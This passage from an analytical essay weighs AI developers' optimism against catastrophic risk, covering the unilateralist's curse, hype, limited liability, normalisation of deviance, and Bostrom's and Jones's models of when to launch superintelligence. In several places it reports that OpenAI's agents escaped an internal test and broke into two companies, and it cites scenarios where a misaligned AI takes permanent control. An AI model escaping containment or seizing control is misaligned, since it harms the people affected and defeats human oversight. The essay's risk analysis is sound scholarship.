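For ten actors, this comes to 1 − 0.841^10, or about 82%. The table also shows the results if every actor uses a higher threshold and launches only when its estimate is above 1.

| Independent actors | Chance of a wrong launch, bar at 0 | Chance of a wrong launch, bar at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend something like this higher bar. Before acting alone, an actor should ask what the step is probably worth, given that everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In their example, where the true values of possible steps are spread evenly around zero, the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

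When there are many actors, the extra caution rarely blocks a good launch. If the launch is truly worth +1, each of ten actors has an even chance of clearing the higher bar, so there is only about a one in a thousand chance that none of them does. A majority vote would prevent more mistakes. With the same errors, six or more of the ten actors would wrongly favour the bad launch only about 0.2% of the time.

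Nobody in this model is greedy or makes biased estimates. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. By contrast, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

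The model only partly fits AI. It assumes actors' errors are independent, but AI developers read much of the same research and hire from one another, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, ten developers would be no more likely to launch wrongly than one, and the figure would fall from 82% back to 16%. The model also assumes a step is worth the same whoever takes it, but a developer may believe a powerful AI system is safer in its own hands than in a rival's.

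The fit also depends on what the developer is doing. It is closest when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone with suitable computers can use to run it, because the company can't recall the copies. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it. Training and internal deployment raise the same problem only if an accident can spread beyond the company, as one did when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

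An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who act alone have often done much good. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. A general rule against acting alone would have held such people back. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may favour mavericks, but reply that earlier societies may have been so deferential to authority that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.

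Readers of the essay argued over whether modern technology is different from earlier technology. One said that new inventions can have irreversible effects on the whole world, and another answered that people in every age could have said the same. But the severity of a technology's worst possible outcome matters more than its novelty. Semmelweis, for example, could have been wrong about handwashing without putting all of humanity at risk.

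### Promises turn into obligations

Optimism also helps people to raise money. Sociologists who study expectations are more interested in what a forecast makes people do now than in whether it comes true. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that promises about a technology turn into requirements, citing the worldwide race to develop high-definition television as one example. When a developer predicts that a technology will be able to do something valuable, funders pay for the work and competitors start their own programmes. The prediction then becomes a target that the developer has to meet.

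*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to establish this field. As summarised in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), it argues that a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. A self-serving forecast can therefore turn out to be right.

Optimism can also fail. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) studied attempts to transplant animal organs into people and compared them with other medical technologies such as gene therapy. People in these fields swung between expecting a revolution and despairing, and failed promises sometimes badly damaged the reputation of a profession or an industry. Most of the people involved could list past predictions that had come to nothing, but they still needed to sound hopeful to keep their field going. They also needed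 to stop the hype before it hurt them.

Governments can get caught in the same way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this creates a "lock-in", because investments have to earn returns and promises have to be kept.

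Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, last longer than ordinary hype. Nobody can check these promises now because they concern a distant and vaguely described future. Vagueness also helps a company survive disappointment. If a product with one narrow purpose fails, the failure is obvious, but a company working towards general intelligence can change its products and keep making the same promise.

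Belsunces Gonçalves also doubted that AGI was technically feasible, but that part of the argument has become less convincing. By the summer of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at one frontier developer, and investors could test many claims about what models can do by using the models themselves. The argument still applies to claims about how good life will be after superintelligence arrives.

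Such claims belong to what Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim call a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to make possible. Powerful institutions keep repeating this vision in public. It is broader than a product forecast because it includes how people ought to live, and it can also imply who should be in charge of bringing that future about.

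Barkett looks for such a vision in two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's much longer *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds the same pattern in both. Both men say they are not prophets but still make prophecies. They treat AGI as the next stage of human history, admit some risks within a hopeful story, and imply that companies like theirs are indispensable. Because Altman and Amodei run rival companies and have good reasons to sound different, Barkett thinks the resemblance comes partly from their shared position as heads of AI companies.

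Barkett chose only two essays, both hopeful, which is limited evidence. Barkett grants that imitation or market pressure may explain some of the resemblance between them, and doesn't examine whether they persuaded anybody. Barkett also makes the broader claim that such visions shut out alternatives, including slower development, by leaving them out. Yet by the end of 2026 Altman had discussed a slowdown with White House officials and Amodei had announced a delay in training, so if their essays made a slower future harder to imagine, the effect didn't last even for them.

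### Builders know more, but about what?

A builder might answer all this by saying that insiders are optimistic because they understand the technology better than their critics do.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The people who produced the technical knowledge knew its weaknesses and were fairly uncertain about it. People who opposed the technology or backed a rival one were very uncertain. Those in between, who were committed to the programme but relied on other people's results, were the least uncertain. A plot of uncertainty against distance from the technical work therefore dips in the middle.

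In an AI company, investors, salespeople and some executives would be in the trough, while the researchers who train and test models would be on the near side of it. Several quotations fit this pattern. Jakub Pachocki and Evan Hubinger, who both warned about alignment, lead technical work, and Marc Andreessen, who wrote the optimists' manifesto, is an investor. But a few memorable quotations aren't enough to establish the curve. Somebody would have to ask researchers, managers and investors the same questions and compare their answers.

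Builders know more than outsiders about what unreleased models can do. Anthropic, for example, knew before the public that Claude Mythos could find old security flaws. Such knowledge helps builders predict whether a model will work, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen once millions of people or thousands of AI agents start using it. Some builders also say that the work is going too fast, and anyone who trusts builders because they are close to the work should take that view seriously too.

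### Whether warnings are a form of advertising

Some critics think that the warnings also serve the companies, because investors might want a share in a technology powerful enough to end the world. Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, call talk of AI safety a "decoy". In their view, companies use the threat of extinction to present themselves as best placed to prevent it, which distracts the public from the money and power they are gathering. McQuillan (2023), in *Predicted benefits, proven harms*, complained that talk of extinction was diverting attention from everyday harms, such as automated decisions about who receives welfare payments.

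In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee about the risks of rogue AI and asked Congress to create an agency that would license AI developers. Vertesi and colleagues point out that established companies can benefit from rules they help write, because such rules may keep newcomers out. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors who claim to be protecting humanity's future can present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty.

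The charge is weaker as a general explanation. McQuillan based it partly on the belief that these systems had nothing close to intelligence, which is hard to maintain after a model has proved a famous open problem in mathematics. Vertesi and colleagues don't rely on that belief, but their theory is difficult to test. They count predictions that AI is inevitable, warnings about its dangers, arguments over what AI is and calls for regulation all as decoys, so it isn't clear what a company or a critic could say that would count against the theory.

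One way to test the charge is to look at what a speaker asks for. Someone who uses a warning as an advertisement should go on to ask for money, trust or a protected market. Altman's request for licences fits fairly well. The pacing petition doesn't, since its signatories asked governments to limit the work they are paid to do. A warning can also be true even if somebody profits from it. Oldenburg and Papyshev recount that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, half a century before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

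### Owners gain early and other people bear the largest losses

Investors can judge the danger correctly and still favour speed, because their share of the gains may be larger than their share of the losses. Companies tend to do too much of anything that has an external cost, as when a factory pollutes a river and pays nothing to the people downstream.

Limited liability makes this worse when the possible harm is very large. Shareholders in a company can lose what they have invested, but the company's victims can't normally make them pay more. Take a company worth $500 billion that is deciding whether to train and release a model. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the model adds $100 billion to the company's value and a 5% chance that it does $10 trillion of damage to other people and bankrupts the company. These figures are invented, but they show how the incentive works:

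- For society as a whole, if the company's profit is the only benefit, the expected result is 0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $10,000 billion, a loss of $405 billion. (Including the shareholders' own losses would make it slightly worse.)
- For the shareholders, the expected result is 0.95 × $100 billion − 0.05 × $500 billion, a gain of $70 billion.

A stricter law on damages wouldn't change the shareholders' calculation, because a court can't collect $10 trillion from a bankrupt company. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem", in which people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it. A government can require insurance or set safety rules in advance. Insurance helps only up to what insurers can pay, and no payment would help after human extinction.

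Builders would die in a human extinction too, which gives them a strong reason to avoid one. But an owner who considers only herself and her family leaves out billions of other deaths. She might reasonably accept a 1% risk to her own life in return for great wealth or a cure for a disease she has. If she takes that risk by building a dangerous model, everyone else faces it too, and most of them get much less in return.

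The gains also tend to come before the harms. Investors may value a company more highly as soon as it has trained a stronger model. Using the model internally can speed up the company's research within weeks, and releasing it brings in customers. The worst harms may take years to appear, and some early shareholders will have sold their shares by then.

Investment in AI is large enough to affect people who have never worked in the field. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that by 2025 OpenAI had raised the largest single funding round of any private technology start-up. If about 40% of the US stock market depends on AI, as Axios reported, a 10% fall in AI-related shares would by itself take about 4% off the whole market. Many people saving for retirement hold some of those shares, perhaps without knowing it. Even those who would prefer AI to develop more slowly could lose money if governments or companies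 slowed the training of new models.

The best economic argument for bold entrants is that inventions also benefit people other than their inventors and investors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created in the second half of the twentieth century. Most of the rest went to consumers. If inventors receive so little of the benefit, perfectly realistic investors would fund too few inventions, and some overconfidence would help correct this. Overconfident founders can also help others learn. In a 2001 model by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch, such founders act on their own information instead of copying the crowd, so other people can see what happens and do better.

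These arguments work well for a failed restaurant or a failed battery design, where the founder and investors bear most of the loss and everyone else can learn from it, but not for a failure that nobody survives. External benefits also don't cancel the case for making companies pay for external costs, because a government can subsidise useful research and still charge those who do it for the damage they cause.

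### Getting used to warning signs

An organisation can also become more optimistic without anyone deciding to take a larger risk. The best-known study of this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, which examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

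Rubber rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage these rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the ring still had a safety margin and that a second ring would back it up, and classed the risk as acceptable. The erosion recurred on later flights and was sometimes worse. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and the engineers took this as support for their analysis. They came to expect damage that they had once considered a departure from the design.

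On the evening before the Challenger launch, the forecast was for unusually cold weather. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would work badly in the cold. They recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest previous launch, about 12°C. NASA managers challenged the evidence, partly because gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

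Vaughan found that the people behind the Challenger launch mostly followed the rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. They worked under pressure to launch, but they had also spent years approving small departures from the design, and each one had made the next easier to accept. She called this the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the common explanation that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule.

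The engineers' mistake was partly statistical. Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times and returned safely each time. If every flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 29% chance of that record. With so few flights, nobody can tell a safe vehicle from one that will probably kill a crew within the next twenty.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. He argued that companies were giving AI systems more freedom to act without checks because nothing had gone badly wrong, and that they were mistaking the absence of an attack for security. The comparison is plausible, although his essay, unlike Vaughan's work, isn't a study of decisions inside a company.

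The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 doesn't yet look like normalisation, because OpenAI disclosed it and paused some of its training. Vaughan's account gives more reason to worry about what happens after the fifth or tenth such incident. The clearest sign of normalisation would be a developer relaxing a written limit on what a model may do because a model had crossed it and no disaster followed. Outsiders might notice this in a released model, but they would be less likely to notice it during training or internal deployment, when only the company's own staff may see the warning signs.

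### Founders who started out afraid

In Anthropic's case, selection can't have favoured people who thought AI was harmless. Vertesi and colleagues, who are critical of the company, report that most of its leaders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't doing enough about existential risk.

Someone who is afraid of AI can still have a reason to found an AI company, but she has to believe that the outcome will be better if her company takes part than if it stays out. This narrower optimism may be justified, since a careful developer might find safety methods that others adopt, or persuade governments to act. But it also depends on her judgment of her own prospects, which Cooper and colleagues' business owners greatly overrated in their own case, and planners who take the inside view make a similar error. The owners would find out within a few years whether their shops had survived, whereas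 a founder who joins the AI race to make it safer can't compare the result with a world in which she stayed out.

Her decision also affects the other developers. Each company that enters out of fear is one more that can train and release powerful models, and it may put more pressure on its rivals. If several companies enter because each believes it will be the most careful, most of them must be wrong, and all of them may have sped up the race.

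## Do the expected benefits of AI outweigh the risk of catastrophe?

Founders' belief that powerful AI is worth its dangers may come from overrating their own companies, but it could still be true. The most serious argument for it depends on how many people will die of other causes while deployment is delayed, not on any company's prospects.

### What a delay costs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, each year without it would mean tens of millions of preventable deaths. Bostrom has spent much of his career warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and he still thinks it could. But he argues that a world without it isn't safe either, since most people now alive will die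 within a few decades.

Dario Amodei made the case for AI's benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicted that AI would let biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, and overcome most cancers and nearly all infectious and inherited diseases. But he was "very skeptical" that a century of progress could happen in a single year, as quoted by Lockwood, who annotated the essay.

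Marc Andreessen was blunter in his manifesto. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Fortune (2023) quotes him as calling deaths that faster AI development would have prevented "a form of murder".

Anyone who counts the deaths caused by delay must also count the expected deaths from going ahead. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the number of people who die from all other causes in a year. Even if superintelligence could end all death the moment it arrived, a year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost, provided the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

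AI has already brought some benefits. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Software owners can now fix the old security flaws that Claude Mythos found, and mathematicians have OpenAI's new proof. These results make it more believable that stronger models would be useful. But they came from existing models, which people could keep using if superintelligence were delayed and nobody trained a stronger model.

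### Forty years or 1,400

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The operation might kill her today, but to judge whether it is worth the risk, she needs to consider how long she would live without it.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. By a launch he means full deployment. Training the system and testing it inside a company come earlier. He assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and someone who kept that risk for good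 would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

That result comes almost entirely from the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, perhaps because it did nothing about ageing itself, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Even that limit would allow a one-in-three chance of killing everybody in return for an average of 20 more years each.

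Bostrom also allows life to become better as well as longer. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. With a constant risk of death, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so a person compares q₀/m₀ with (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is better if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

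| Remaining life after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Limit if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

In his example of a 20% chance of extinction, Königs did not say how large the benefit would be compared with the loss. On Bostrom's figures, a person stands to gain 1,360 years and lose 40, so the benefit is 34 times the loss. Someone who accepted those figures could put the risk of extinction at 20% or even 90% and still count as an optimist.

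In this calculation, x covers only extinction. Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might leave some or all people alive, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher still. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives an economic reason why such an AI might spare people. If it wanted resources, it might gain more by taking a share of what people produce each year than by taking everything once. But Thompson finds that people fare worse as the AI's power over them grows, and in several of his cases they survive but permanently lose control, which is itself a catastrophe by most definitions. Some of these lives could be worse than death, which the calculation can't represent because it counts an outcome as either 1,400 good years or nothing.

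### When to launch

"Now or never" isn't the real choice, because people could also launch later, after more work on safety. Bostrom therefore lets the risk shrink over time. If it starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, then after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The average person's expected remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the time that people live before the launch. The second multiplies the share of people who survive until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best moment to launch is

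t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. With m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
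| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early makes more sense when progress on safety is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays make sense at rates in between, mostly when the starting risk is high.

Substituting t* into the risk formula gives the risk of launching when the waiting ends, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which doesn't depend on the initial risk. If safety improves by 10% a year, this risk is 19%, so the people in the table who wait 9.4 years still accept that chance of killing everyone. If safety improves by 50% a year, the risk at launch is 3.4%.

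These thresholds depend heavily on how fast people die while they wait, and the model overstates that rate. Bostrom gives everybody the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. That produces the right average remaining life expectancy, but in a world of 8.2 billion people it would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times his own figure of 170,000 a day. In reality, most people who die are old, so far fewer people would die during a delay of five or ten years than the model implies.

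Overstating the death rate can reverse the model's advice. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, reaching 7% after ten years. Launching today gives an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years of life. In Bostrom's model, 22% of people die during a ten-year wait, so waiting gives only about 1,020 years. At the real death rate, roughly 8% would die, and waiting gives about 1,210. This correction lengthens the best delay from eight months to roughly a decade. It doesn't support waiting indefinitely, because most people now alive would still miss their chance of a much longer life if the delay lasted half a century.

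Bostrom adjusts the model in several other ways. If people discount future years of life at 3% a year, the launch is worth less to them, and the 9.4-year delay becomes 11.3 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good, they should launch somewhat sooner. Even a life a thousand times better wouldn't change the date much more, because at that point almost all that matters is surviving to see it. People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Allowing for this makes them wait longer, but most delays remain modest with the mild risk aversion he takes from health economics.

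### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety work will probably progress fastest just after someone builds a system capable of superintelligence. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

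Bostrom sums up the advice from this version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios it is better to have the system sooner than the world otherwise would. Once the system exists, the best plan is usually to pause for a few months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Bostrom also models the effect of safety tests. Developers start without knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, they run another test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Even tests this weak help, because developers can launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom adds that this helps only if the people in charge base the decision on the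 results.

One weakness in the advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launch is that the model assumes only the launch can cause a catastrophe. Researchers who study the finished system during the pause and use it in their work are already deploying it internally. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test in July 2026, and a superintelligent system could presumably escape more easily. Bostrom considers that the world might become more dangerous during the pause, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons, and he concludes that the pause should then be shorter. But if the trained system is itself the danger, building it sooner brings part of the risk forward, before the burst of safety work has begun.

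Bostrom says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to less careful developers. A company can pause only while it is ahead of its rivals.

### What extra wealth is worth

AI's supporters promise economic growth as well as cures, but growth justifies much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

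In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile if this multiple is less than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, and they stop using the AI when the multiple reaches 10.

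If γ is 1, they stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and they have taken a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk. Doubling the yearly danger to 2% lowers the ratio to 5, which is less than 6, so they should never start under either value of γ. Jones made up both yearly risk figures for illustration. The same person could rationally want to use AI for 40 years or shut it down today, depending on a one-percentage-point difference in yearly risk that nobody can measure.

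His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept with 10% growth and in an extreme case, a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| How fast consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
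| γ just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because the model limits how good money can make a year of life. It sets no such limit on the value of living longer, which is, as Jones puts it, "in the same units" as extinction. Halving the death rate, which he takes to mean living 200 years instead of 100, raises the acceptable risk from 2% or 5% to more than 25%.

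The gap between 2% and 97% therefore overstates how much Jones and Bostrom disagree. If superintelligence makes people rich without extending their lives, only a small risk of extinction is worth taking, unless γ is close to 1. Large risks are worth taking if it lets people live for centuries, so the case for accepting a serious chance of catastrophe depends almost entirely on medical progress.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than either. In their model of an AI that takes over the economy, a planner acting for humanity would spend heavily to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up the technology altogether if the risk could not be eliminated. They find that these results change only if there is no limit to how good a year of life can become.

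Jones's table, like Bostrom's first calculation, compares launching now with never launching. Jones points out that it may be better to wait until the risk is as low as it can get and make the comparison then. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added pauses and safety progress to the model. In August 2025, a correction reported that the analysis had missed some cases in which pausing is best because of an error in the code.

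### Paying to reduce the risk

Even someone who would accept a high risk of catastrophe for the benefits of AI should want to reduce that risk. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they evaluate safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

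The best level of spending on safety depends on how much it reduces the risk. Jones starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would get halfway to that maximum. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he also ran ten million simulations with different ones, and the best level averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

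None of this counts future generations. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones's effectiveness figures are guesses, and he makes this clear by varying them widely. The monetary value of a life is better established, but agencies use it for small risks to some people, such as the risks from polluted air. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's own risk is the same. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and anyone who agrees should spend more to reduce the risk and accept less of it.

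### Whose lives count, and who decides

Bostrom's paper, subtitled *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. This matters a great deal, because people who would be born in 2100 lose nothing if superintelligence arrives in 2060 instead of 2030, but would never exist if it killed their ancestors. In 2003, Bostrom argued that even very long delays could be right for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

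Counting future people can favour taking more risk. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. He holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives mean a much larger population, and he counts everyone in it. But he is again comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a later, safer launch would give future generations the same long lives, their interests are a reason to wait.

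The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He fears that politicians and executives will use Bostrom's paper to justify racing ahead, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Philosophers often do this, and Bostrom labels the assumption clearly. Still, a reader could easily remember the surgery analogy and the 97% figure but forget that the argument counts only existing people.

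Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what living people want. He guesses, without offering a survey, that the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. He takes this as evidence that old people value more life, even in poor health. It also suggests that they would be reluctant to gamble with the life they have.

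The surgery comparison fails most clearly on consent. A heart patient accepts the risk for herself, and a failed operation leaves the other patients no worse off, whereas superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which even he considers excessive, but he thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. They are far from having it, and in the United States almost two-thirds of adults think AI is developing too fast.

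One could object that the dying have not agreed to wait. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, and he thinks that giving priority to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed. Under Häggström's rule, a majority of healthy people might outvote them. This is a real drawback, but the majority could reverse a vote to wait the following year, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody alive to reconsider.

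### Medicine without superintelligence

The medical argument also assumes that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Bostrom treats other routes as a special case. If people became confident that ordinary research would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Fewer people would die during those 50 years of safety work than in ten years at present death rates.

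In his model, better medicine doesn't always make a long pause best. If the death rate falls to its lowest level before the launch and people discount the future at 3% a year, the best pause grows only moderately, because impatience then matters more than mortality. It grows much more if the discount rate is lower and the remaining risk is high.

AI that is useful in biology but falls well short of superintelligence might bring about such progress. Jones notes that AI already helps with protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images. Anyone who expects this kind of AI to transform medicine soon has less reason to hurry towards the more dangerous kind. Amodei forecasts that very powerful AI could deliver a century's progress in a decade, but if weaker systems delivered even a third of that, delaying very powerful AI would cause far fewer deaths.

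### How fast the benefits could arrive

Treatments also have to reach patients. According to *Uneven Frontiers*, a newsletter from Andreessen's investment firm a16z, the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled over the past decade, while approvals have stayed at about 50 a year. Although the firm has good reason to emphasise what AI can do for medicine, the newsletter says the main obstacle has been clinical trials and development rather than drug discovery.

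Amodei has suggested that a clinical trial could take a single year. In reply, Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* points out that better drugs don't speed up recruiting a thousand patients at ten hospitals, satisfying regulators or shipping temperature-sensitive vials across the country.

Kapoor and colleagues generalise the point. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. An earlier essay by two of them, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt AI decades after the underlying advances. Kapoor and colleagues are also impatient with anyone who points to slow clinical trials without asking whether regulators could speed them up, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

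Bostrom partly agrees. He doubts that AI just short of general intelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. In his model, though, the death rate drops as soon as someone launches superintelligence. He could answer that a superintelligence would find ways around these obstacles, a view Kapoor and colleagues call technological determinism, but nobody can test that claim before such a system exists.

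A lag between launch and cure barely changes Bostrom's first result. If treatments took 20 years to reach people, the limit would fall only from 97% to 95%, because the potential gain of 1,400 years is so large. A fixed lag would also have little effect on the best launch date, because delaying launch by a year would still delay every cure by a year.

Delaying superintelligence does less harm if hospitals and regulators change at their own pace, whenever it arrives. Suppose they could not handle a large number of new treatments before 2040. Most patients would then get those treatments at about the same time whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2031, so a three-year delay for safety work would cause few additional deaths. By contrast, reforming clinical trials would help patients soon, using drugs that existing AI can help find, without increasing the risk of extinction.

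The argument that delay does harm is much stronger for self-driving cars, which Kapoor and colleagues use as their example of people resisting a useful technology, than for powerful AI. The cars already exist, a crash harms a limited number of people, and a city can withdraw a faulty model. If they are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the roads means more people die now.

Slow institutions may delay AI's cures more than its harms. A new drug needs the cooperation of regulators, doctors and patients, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into two companies without anyone's permission. Kapoor and colleagues want society to prepare for such failures, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience takes time to build, and the sooner a developer trains a stronger model, the less time society has to build it.

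## When waiting is worth its cost

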